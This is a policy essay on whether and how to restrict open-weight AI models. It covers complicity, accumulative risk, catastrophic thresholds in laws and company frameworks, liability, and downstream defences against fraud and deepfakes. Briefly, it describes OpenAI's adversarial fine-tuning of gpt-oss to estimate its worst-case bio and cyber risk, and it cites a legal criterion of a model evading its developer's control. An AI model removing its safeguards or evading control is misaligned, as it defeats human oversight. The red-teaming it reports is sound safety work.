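By this test, a general-purpose language model is like a car. A model fine-tuned to make sexual images of a named woman without her consent, or built to depict child abuse, is like a flamethrower. A general image generator that its developer knowingly trained on pornography is harder to classify, because many people use such models to make lawful images of fictional or consenting adults. The test gives good grounds for acting against people who make or share the specialised models, but much weaker grounds for punishing a developer who released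 the general model they were built on.

Ferzan thinks the test lets too many suppliers off. Criminal law often requires that a helper wanted the crime to happen, so a prisoner who hands another a knife, knowing what it is for, may not be liable. A developer of open weights also knows, statistically, that some downloaders will commit crimes. But the prisoner knows who will use the knife and can easily refuse to help him without burdening anyone else. A developer can't pick out the offenders among millions of downloads and would have to refuse everyone. That is troubling because, as *Indirect Crimes* argues, liability for other people's wrongs can make one's freedom to do valuable things depend on whether strangers behave themselves. The article counts this against some such laws, but not all.

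Someone who is reckless may still bear some responsibility. Duff and Marshall give the example of a person who leaves a gun and ammunition in a car, where a thief might find them. They suggest that citizens may have a duty to consider how their conduct could help others do harm, but they think people would disagree about how far this duty goes. A sensible legislator would therefore write specific rules about who may own a gun and how to store it. For an image model, a comparable duty might be to remove abuse photographs from the training data, which leaves honest users with nearly everything they wanted.

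Such rules don't have to treat everyone who breaks them as the cause of a particular injury. Duff and Marshall distinguish two reasons for making conduct a crime. The conduct may itself be harmful or dangerous, or prohibiting it may efficiently prevent harm even if some of the people covered pose no danger. A licence requirement for open weights could rest on the second reason without accusing every developer of complicity in sexual abuse. But it would have to prevent enough harm to justify the burden on people who did nothing wrong, and it may prevent very little if offenders simply switch models.

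Fair imputation doesn't separate diffuse harms from catastrophes either. A terrorist who uses an open model to make a pathogen chooses to do so, just as a fraudster chooses to steal, and making pathogens is not a general model's core function. If a stranger's free choice fully excused the developer in one case, it would in the other too. The difference has to come from something else, such as the gravity of the harm or the chance of stopping the offender in time.

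### Can small disruptions build up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that many small harms might together lead to a catastrophe, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. On what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, the danger from AI is an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some shock causes a permanent collapse.

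If that happened, the argument over aggregation would be largely irrelevant. Nobody would need to show that enough spam is as bad as a death, because the spam would have helped cause deaths.

The paper illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation and fake media have destroyed trust, insecure household devices give criminals a way into essential systems, surveillance has spread, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, false stories feed riots, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts turn into wider wars, with each problem making the others harder to repair.

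The harms that open-weight models contribute to fit this account only if they damage systems that society relies on, and the damage spreads faster than people can repair it. Abuse imagery mostly doesn't fit, because it can devastate its victims without making a power grid or a banking system more fragile. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. This is no reason to care less about abuse imagery, since a harm can be very grave without leading to wider ones.

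Fraud and deepfakes fit better, because they could make people distrust genuine calls, messages and videos, including emergency warnings. Financial losses are a poor measure of that danger, but even the FTC's highest estimate of yearly fraud losses is less than 1 per cent of the US economy. British losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police have fallen, which is some evidence that defences can keep up and that fraud does not lead to ever more fraud without limit. Spam and harassment could contribute to the same loss of trust, but nobody has measured an effect on anything as large as a country's ability to govern itself.

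Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that accumulative risk is too complex to predict by arguing that this is a reason to build better monitoring. That is fair, but a hypothesis that can't be tested without such monitoring is not yet good evidence for a particular restriction. Kasirzadeh's scenario also depends on more than small harms. An attack on three continents' power grids triggers it, and it includes AI-assisted bioterrorism, so a rule aimed only at catastrophic capabilities might cover some of its worst elements.

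Accumulative risk isn't a clear reason to withhold weights either. Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the development of the most advanced systems, but for accumulating risks proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking system. Several of the pressures in the 2040 scenario, including mass surveillance and job losses, could come from closed models just as easily. A general restriction on open weights could worsen another of those pressures, the concentration of AI in a handful of companies.

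## Why do most AI laws and company policies set catastrophic thresholds?

Legislators and companies wrote most of these rules for a handful of very large models, and left fraud, harassment and abuse imagery to other laws and policies. People usually defend a catastrophic threshold by arguing that nobody can undo a catastrophe or safely learn from one, that few developers could pay for the damage, and that the threshold restrains officials. These are good reasons to act early against a pandemic, but weaker reasons for the thresholds that legislators chose. An argument closely similar to the one about payment also favours acting early on diffuse harms.

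The wording varies more than the common label "catastrophic" suggests:

| Rule | Deciding words | Do separate incidents add up? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" | Only for some attacks | Yes |
| California, SB 53; New York, RAISE Act as amended | "arising from a single incident" | No | No |
| European Union, AI Act | "due to their reach" | Arguably | Yes, for the most advanced models |
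| US Congress, FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | "arising from a single incident" | No | Yes, by emergency order |
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | "instantaneous or irremediable" | Unclear | Yes, by the company's choice |
| Meta, framework of February 2025 | "uniquely enable" | Unclear | Yes, by the company's choice |

### California and New York

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to Bennett (2025) in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*. The bill's term was "critical harm", which included mass casualties from biological and similar weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. Because the bill's wording covered a "series" of cyberattacks, a court could have added together the damage from several. Nothing on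 its list resembled a sexual deepfake or an ordinary scam. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Smaller models were already just as dangerous when used to make abuse imagery.

Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also be doing one of the following:

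- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 set the number of victims at 100. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an early version that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The words "scheme, or course of conduct" might have covered a gang that used one model to rob thousands of people. The final law requires fewer victims, but they must all be harmed in one incident. A lawyer could still argue that an automated campaign that robbed a million people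 in an afternoon was one incident. Crimes by unconnected offenders against unconnected victims are not one incident on any natural reading, however large the total harm. The AI-related crimes reported to the FBI in 2025 involved losses of $893 million, close to a billion, but those losses were spread across 22,364 complaints.

Deleting "single incident" would not be enough to bring most diffuse harms into SB 53, because the law also lists what the model must be doing. Making abuse imagery isn't on that list. Theft "by false pretense" is, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a scammer who tells a model what to write is overseeing it.

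The law also applies only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Stability AI reported that it trained the first Stable Diffusion for about 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. Each chip can do at most about 312 trillion operations a second at the precision usual for training, so the total was no more than

150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²³

or about one six-hundredth of the threshold. The legislature meant to leave such models out. Its findings speak of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", though they add that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

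SB 53's catastrophic threshold determines which risks large developers must write about, but the law gives nobody the power to block a model's release, even if the model meets every part of the definition. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law covers open weights, because to "deploy" a model includes making it available for "modification" or "copying". A developer may still publish the weights if it tells the truth and follows its own framework.

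One exclusion in SB 53 addresses the problem of small steps that add up. The law disregards information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook that already contains the information, but not to a rival's open-weight model.

New York made a similar retreat. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to changes, which she signed in March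 2026. The changes take effect on 1 January 2027.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the earlier text and adopts California's definition almost word for word. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion threshold. The bill mainly requires disclosure and reporting. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Duties under other laws stay in place, so New Yorkers who suffer fraud or deepfake abuse keep whatever remedies those laws offer. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law of this type, and a bill in the Illinois General Assembly has the same single-incident definition.

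### The European Union's "systemic risk"

The EU AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model to the many products that other companies build on it. The Act does not set a minimum number of deaths or require the harm to come from a single incident.

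Harm from many separate misuses fits this definition much better than California's. One of the act's recitals, which explain its purpose, gives the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content as an example of systemic risk. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which tells developers how they can comply, requires signatories to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also asks them to consider other risks, such as CSAM and NCII.

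The harm must still come from "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The first Stable Diffusion used at most a sixtieth of that. The European Commission can designate a model below that threshold only if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. The definition therefore covers diffuse harms but excludes many of the models that contribute to them. It might apply to fraud that relies on an advanced language model, but probably not to nude images from an old image generator.

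The EU act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, even if they publish the weights. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, but the Commission could act before or soon after a release. As worded, the act could therefore let officials restrict an advanced model's weights because of diffuse harm, unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

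### From monitoring to blocking in Washington

The US government considered restricting open model weights in 2024 but decided against it for the time being. President Biden had asked NTIA to study widely available weights for "dual-use foundation models", very large models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. NTIA's chapter on policy options, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, compares restricting such weights with monitoring them and with promoting openness.

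NTIA accepted that a restriction might keep some dangerous tools, such as models trained on biological data, from people who would misuse them. But it would also hamper outside research, including safety research, and could drive talent and investment abroad. If other countries kept publishing weights, the risk would remain. Some commenters told the agency that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech, although legal scholars dispute this. Monitoring would cost the government a lot of money, would require companies to disclose sensitive information, and might achieve little if the government did it badly. NTIA still recommended that the government collect evidence, build the capacity to evaluate models, and keep the option of restricting them later.

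The agency also discussed diffuse harm, warning that a restriction based on model size could miss important risks because people make CSAM and NCII with open models "well below the 10 billion parameter threshold" of the models it was studying. NTIA's example, Stable Diffusion 3, came in sizes from 800 million to 8 billion parameters (roughly the same thing as weights). This is good evidence that a ban designed for catastrophe would do little about abuse imagery. It isn't evidence that abuse imagery is too minor to justify its own ban, because the president hadn't asked about that. Such a ban would have to cover small models, which are much cheaper to make and have many more developers.

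By December 2026 Congress was considering much stronger measures than monitoring. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest threshold. The July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) repeats the figures of 50 people and $1 billion and the phrase "single incident". According to the tracker BillTrack50, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would have to report a much wider range of incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident need not involve any harm, and concludes that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on large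 events. Trahan has since revised the bill.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Jacobs describes an emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Spam that builds up over years is not an immediate danger, but a video model that would predictably produce thousands of abuse videos in its first week might be, so the scope of this power depends heavily on how the final text defines those words. Hashim and colleagues note that the emergency power would start almost at once, while most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

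Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest in one respect, because it would require approval before an advanced model's release even without an emergency. The regulator's criteria for approval would then matter more than any definition of catastrophe. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill as oversight of the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development, which does not seem to include small image generators.

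A separate group of senators is negotiating its own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let them challenge a blocked release in federal court. Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, has spoken of biological and nuclear threats. He also cancelled an earlier committee session on AI to concentrate on child safety legislation, which suggests that some politicians think the two kinds of harm belong in different bills. The July version of the FRONTIER Act made a similar division. It would have overridden state laws on frontier-model transparency, audits and incident reports, but left states free to protect consumers and minors.

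Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills does not mention open weights. But a bill can restrict them without naming them, since a rule requiring approval before release applies to downloadable models as well as hosted ones. A 2025 Senate bill on congress.wiki is more explicit and defines deployment to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that a developer could deploy a covered model only if it took part in a federal evaluation programme and handed over its code, data and weights on request.

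The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 could be stricter still. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If this duty extends to copies on other people's computers, no open-weight developer can meet it, and the bill would effectively ban publishing those systems' weights. SB 1047 avoided this by applying its shutdown requirement only to models the developer still controlled.

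### OpenAI, Meta and the gpt-oss release

Companies had set catastrophic thresholds for themselves before most of these laws existed. SB 53's findings describe the major developers' frameworks as an "industry best practice", and the only shortcoming they identify is that some developers report too little. To that extent, California's law made an existing company practice mandatory and kept its focus on catastrophe.

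OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm doesn't have to come from a single incident. The FTC's highest estimate of American consumers' fraud losses in 2024, $195.9 billion, is close to the financial threshold, though only some of that fraud involved AI. But the framework tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with the tools of 2021, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

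Sexual deepfakes meet most of these criteria. They plainly happen, and hotlines count some of them. In 2021 a schoolboy could not easily make a convincing one from a few photographs. The harm to the victim is often irremediable, because nobody can reliably withdraw an image once it circulates. The main criterion they fail is severity, and they fail it only if "grave injury" means physical injury.

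OpenAI applied this framework when it published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Because users could remove the safeguards, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before its release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how they fine-tuned it on biological tasks with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges in a programming environment. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the framework's "High" level. In biology, it did slightly better than other open-weight models but did not substantially advance what such models could do. An internal safety group reviewed the results and agreed that the model did not reach "High".

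OpenAI also measured how often the unaltered model refused requests for content such as harassment, hateful material and sexual material involving minors. But its worst-case experiments covered only biology and hacking. For diffuse harms, it therefore tested a safeguard that it knew users could remove.

OpenAI's framework did not require the company to assess whether releasing gpt-oss would add to widespread smaller harms. The release may well have added little, since gpt-oss writes text and can't make pictures, and earlier open models could already write scam emails.

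Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. If it would, Meta stops development. If the model would help significantly but not be enough by itself, Meta does not release it. The word "uniquely" makes this a test of marginal risk, so a model that only matches what is already available can pass, even if people do a lot of harm with such models in total. Meta wrote this standard and can change it, although SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks.

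### Can anyone undo the harm, or learn from it?

Defenders of a catastrophic threshold argue that money can't compensate the dead, and that society may not get another chance after a bad enough event. They say diffuse harms leave society intact and able to correct its mistakes.

Catastrophes are not always harder to compensate than smaller harms. A bank can refund a fraud victim, but nobody can restore a child's privacy once offenders are trading images of her, even if a court awards her damages. A cyberattack that destroys a billion dollars' worth of equipment meets SB 53's threshold, although insurance could cover much of the loss.

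The point about learning is stronger, but it supports a much higher threshold than the one in SB 53. Single air crashes have killed several times more than 50 people, and investigators have used the findings to make flying safer. A large hurricane does far more than $1 billion of damage. Societies recover and learn from both. If the aim is to prevent harms that allow no second attempt, the threshold should be closer to a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid.

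Diffuse harm is also harder to correct through experience when it comes through published weights, because a developer can apply what it learns to the next release but not to copies people already have. Stability AI changed its training data three months after it released Stable Diffusion, but the first version remained available and people kept using it.

Part of the argument still holds: waiting for better evidence is more dangerous when the possible harm is catastrophic. If a government waits a year for better evidence on sexual deepfakes, it accepts another year of them, and possibly the lasting effects of whatever developers publish in the meantime. With engineered viruses, millions of people may die before the government gets better evidence. It is therefore reasonable to act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic, but this gives no reason to ignore diffuse harm once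 the evidence is good.

### Who could pay, and who would sue?

A government can discourage dangerous conduct by letting victims sue afterwards or by setting rules beforehand. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice depends on whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He thought that companies' better knowledge and the lower cost of running a liability system generally favour liability, while the possibility that companies could not pay or would not be sued favours regulation.

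The two factors that favour regulation can be written as one formula. Suppose that a developer spends x on precautions, that p(x) is the remaining chance of harm, and that h is the size of the harm. The best level of precaution for society minimises x + p(x)h. A developer that can pay at most y, and faces a chance q that victims sue and win, will instead minimise

x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)

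If q is below 100 per cent or y is below h, the developer takes only part of the harm into account and spends too little on precautions. Some invented figures show how this works:

| | One catastrophe | A million frauds of $500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $500 billion | $500 million |
| Most the developer can pay | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Share of the harm for which victims sue and win | 100% | 1% |
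| What the developer expects to pay if the harm occurs | $5 billion | $5 million |
| Share of the harm it takes into account | 1% | 1% |

Liability gives a developer little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because it couldn't pay the damages, and equally little to prevent frauds, because it wouldn't have to pay for them. Anyone who wants rules in advance for catastrophes because liability fails therefore has the same reason to want them for frauds.

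Diffuse harm makes suing difficult in all the ways Shavell described. A person who loses £20 won't hire a lawyer, a victim may not discover the harm for years, and it may be impossible to trace it to whoever helped cause it. Victims of sexual deepfakes have lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile, but many don't know who made the pictures or which tool they used. Even if they find out, a court may decide that the legal cause was the offender's crime rather than the model's release. The same reasoning could also protect a developer whose model a terrorist used.

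Current laws don't closely follow the argument that rules are needed where developers can't pay for the harm they cause. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Google's parent company takes in several hundred billion dollars a year and could easily pay for a $1 billion accident. A small company or hobbyist who publishes an abusive image model could not pay even a few victims, yet the law exempts them. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act defend a similar design on other grounds. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes a supporter who welcomes the act for sparing smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". That aim is reasonable, but it is in tension with regulating developers who can't pay.

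The cost of running each system is a better reason to treat the harms differently. Liability costs money only after someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to examine harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Examining the most advanced models is manageable because few companies make them. Stan's report names only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States. Examining image models would be much harder. Kamachee and colleagues counted 56,276 sexual adaptations of three Stable Diffusion versions on one website. A government could not sensibly review each adaptation before publication, but it could set simple standards for the few original models and for the websites that host the adaptations.

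Differences in knowledge don't clearly favour either system. A developer knows its model's training data and test results, but a government may know more about how people build weapons. When harms are diffuse, police, banks and hotlines see what offenders do, while the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't.

Some politicians would divide the work between liability and regulation. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on one day in October 2026, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" risks. Easier lawsuits would help people with large, traceable losses but would do little for a million people who had each lost £20, unless they could sue as a group. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act's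 liability rules as covering unintended actions that a model takes against third parties, which would leave out a swindler who uses a model as intended. Shavell thought the best policy would often combine liability with regulation, because they fail in different situations.

Regulation in Shavell's sense includes any safety standard that applies before harm occurs, so it need not mean withholding a model. His analysis assumes that more precaution lowers the chance of harm. Withholding one more image generator may hardly lower that chance, even where liability works badly, because people can use other generators. Withholding the first model to make a new weapon feasible could lower it a great deal. This difference supports catastrophic thresholds better than the argument about who can pay, though the support weakens as open-weight models catch up.

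### Does a threshold restrain officials?

Almost any capable language model can help with fraud, because it can write a persuasive email. If officials could block a model for contributing to fraud, they could block nearly any model, and might target developers the government disliked. That danger is greater if model weights are a form of speech. The best argument for a threshold of 50 deaths is that it prevents officials from blocking most models.

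A numerical threshold restrains officials less than it appears to, because it sets how large the harm must be but not how likely. SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. This ambiguity matters little in a disclosure law, but it would matter much more if the government could use the same standard to stop a release.

Catastrophic risk is also hard to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed policy framework, objects that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, self-improvement, or even the ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. The framework uses "severe risk" to trigger evaluations, whistleblower protections and liability, but doesn't define the term. The institute points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later,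 officials still hadn't settled which incidents must be reported under it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar criticism of the emergency powers that California and members of Congress proposed in November 2026.

A rule about diffuse harm can be more exact than one about severe risk. A ban on publishing image models trained on known abuse photographs leaves officials less room for judgement than a ban on publishing models that pose a severe risk, because investigators can compare the training data with lists of known images. Legislatures can limit discretion for harms of any size by writing tests that outsiders can check.

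A threshold in one statute also does not stop officials from using another. For example, the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic relied on export controls, which are not subject to SB 53's thresholds of 50 victims and $1 billion.

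## How well do rules on use, content and services work?

Downstream rules work best where a company already handles the harmful transaction and loses money if it lets one through. After Britain made banks refund fraud victims, the value of scam payments fell by about a fifth. Rules against sexual imagery have achieved much less so far, and none of them provides a way to detect a picture that someone makes and keeps on a private computer.

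### The choke-point argument

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a 2023 Stanford policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, argues that policymakers can often do more at choke points, the few places that harm from many sources must pass through, than at the model. The researchers made the same case in the journal *Science* in 2024. Anyone can write false news stories, for example, but an influence campaign needs a social network to spread them. A phishing email has to get past the mail provider, the browser and the operating system before it does any damage.

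Acting at a choke point also spares lawful users. When a social network removes an abusive picture, it doesn't affect someone who uses the same model to design furniture. Rules on developers are less selective. If the law made developers liable for whatever people do with modified copies, open developers would suffer most, because they can't control those copies. AI as Normal Technology's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a summary by some of the same researchers, calls such liability a de facto ban on open models. Licensing only models trained with a lot of computing power would miss the small image generators that do the best-documented harm.

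The brief's conclusion about sexual imagery is more tentative than its conclusions about other examples. It acknowledges that open image models make such pictures substantially easier to produce, and that safeguards on closed models work relatively well here. It leaves open whether action against social networks and sites such as Civitai would work better than action on models. The summary, by contrast, says such sites are likely to be the better target, and notes that Civitai let users offer bounties for models that produced pornography of real people. Neither text measures the effects of any action against these sites.

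The phishing example also leaves out many of the most costly frauds, which need no malicious software because the victim is persuaded to send the money. Bommasani and colleagues say that the danger usually lies in the malicious software that comes with the email, which modern computers are good at blocking. Frauds that don't use it can be stopped at several other points, of which the mail provider is the first and the bank is the last.

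### Stopping spam before anyone reads it

Spam defences act earliest. A filter scores each incoming message on evidence such as its wording, its links, the sender's record and how many similar messages are arriving elsewhere. The provider rejects messages that score too high or sends them to a junk folder. A stricter filter catches more spam but also more genuine mail.

Sender authentication deals with forged addresses. The original email system did not check whether a message really came from the address in its "From" line, so engineers later added three standards:

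- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC ties those two checks to the address the reader sees, and lets the owner ask other servers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

These checks don't examine the text, so a better language model does not help a forger pass them. But a criminal can register a domain that resembles a bank's and authenticate it correctly. A criminal who takes over a supplier's real mailbox passes all three checks, which helps explain why business email compromise is still so costly. Filters are also weaker against a message written for one person, because there are no similar copies to compare it with, and language models have made such messages easy to produce. Scams that arrive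 by phone or through a social network don't pass through email filters.

Volume matters too. If senders post N messages and filters stop a share f of them, the number that arrive is

N × (1 − f)

If spammers send a million messages and a filter stops 99 per cent, 10,000 arrive. If AI lets the spammers double their output, the filter has to stop 99.5 per cent to keep the number at 10,000. Filters probably stop the great majority of bulk spam, but the exact share is hard to measure because providers can count the messages they catch more easily than the ones they miss.

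### Making banks pay for fraud

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The rule, made by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days. It may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse a customer who took too little care, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist.

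The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each bear half the cost. A criminal needs an account to receive the payment, and before the rule the bank that provided this account generally paid nothing. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) gives average refund rates for 2023, when many large banks followed a voluntary code: 68 per cent of losses at banks in the code and 17 per cent at the others. Applied to a scam of £10,000, those averages show how the incentive changed:

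| Who bears the loss | 2023, victim's bank outside the code | 2023, victim's bank in the code | Now, if the claim qualifies in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | £8,300 | £3,200 | £0 |
| Victim's bank | £1,700 | £6,800 | £5,000 |
| Bank that received the money | £0 | £0 | £5,000 |

Banks in the voluntary code may even pay less than before when one of their own customers is scammed. But every bank now has a reason to look for criminals among its account holders. The rule also avoids the two weaknesses of lawsuits as a deterrent, since victims don't have to sue and banks can generally afford to pay. Nobody has to find out whether the criminal used AI, or which model, so the rule works equally well against fraud that uses open-weight models, closed models or no AI.

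Frontier Economics, which the regulator commissioned, collected data from 23 firms that handle 95 per cent of payments on Britain's main instant-payment system. In the first year of the rule, the monthly value of scams was about 21 per cent lower than in 2023, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from around 40,000 a month to 35,000. UK Finance reported a rise in 2025, but it counts cases when banks close them, and many of the investment scam cases closed that year probably began before the rule took effect.

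It is less certain that the rule caused the fall, because every bank came under it at the same time and there is no comparison group. The evaluation found the largest falls at firms with the highest earlier fraud rates, as one would expect if the incentive worked, but firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway. Interviews and surveys are better evidence, because firms named the rule as an important reason for tightening their controls. Some long-running scams from the first year had also not come to light when the firms supplied their data.

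Some of the fraud may have moved to payments the rule does not cover, such as international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts. Losses to international scams rose by about £39 million a year. If the rule caused all of that rise, it displaced more than half of the £73 million it appeared to save. The firms also spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Counting the displacement, and £18 million of likely savings that the data don't yet show, the evaluation puts the net result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. In the evaluation's view, the true result is still positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

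The share of losses that victims recover depends on which losses one counts. Across all authorised push payment scams, it rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The regulator's announcement, PSR's *Payment fraud falls by £73m*, gives 97 per cent for claims within the rule's scope. The PSR's data page (2026) gives 88 per cent, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026. That implies total losses of about £359 million, but UK Finance recorded £460.9 million through the same payment system in 2025 alone. The 88 per cent figure must therefore leave out many losses, so 65 per cent is the better guide to how victims fare overall.

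Victims made 438,300 claims in those 18 months, and 31 per cent fell outside the scope. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), the regulator planned to begin a formal consultation in December 2026, after the review found that refunds were still inconsistent.

The criminal often keeps the money, so a refund moves the loss from the victim to the banks, and it doesn't undo the distress. The extra checks that the rule encourages are more valuable, because they can stop a payment before it goes through. Some people interviewed for the evaluation complained that the rule puts the burden on banks, when much of this fraud starts on social networks and over the phone.

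### Removing sexual images after publication

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, applies at a later stage than either of these defences. Under the Act, it is a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so, whether a camera or an AI model produced the image. Publishing an image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, and an image of a child up to three. The offence does not cover someone who makes an image and shows it to nobody.

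Since 19 May 2026, the act has also required websites and apps that host users' posts to give victims a way to request an image's removal, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). Within 48 hours of a valid request, they must take down the image and any identical copies they know of. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. The FTC enforces these duties and runs a website where victims can report platforms that ignore them.

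Officials began enforcing the act quickly. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, lists reminders to at least 15 large companies before the deadline, warning letters to a dozen others the day after it, and two arrests announced by federal prosecutors in New York. These steps show that officials take the law seriously, but not how many images came down or how quickly, so the share of cases that the act resolves is unknown.

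The 48 hours start only when the victim requests removal, and the victim must first discover that the picture exists. A fake nude can spread through a school in an afternoon. Anyone who saved it can post it on another platform, where the victim must make a new request. A cropped version may not count as an identical copy. Orrick adds that platforms need only make "reasonable efforts" to find copies, and that nobody knows yet what this means. The act can limit how long an image circulates and deter some people from posting one, but it can't restore the victim's privacy.

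### Acting against "nudify" services

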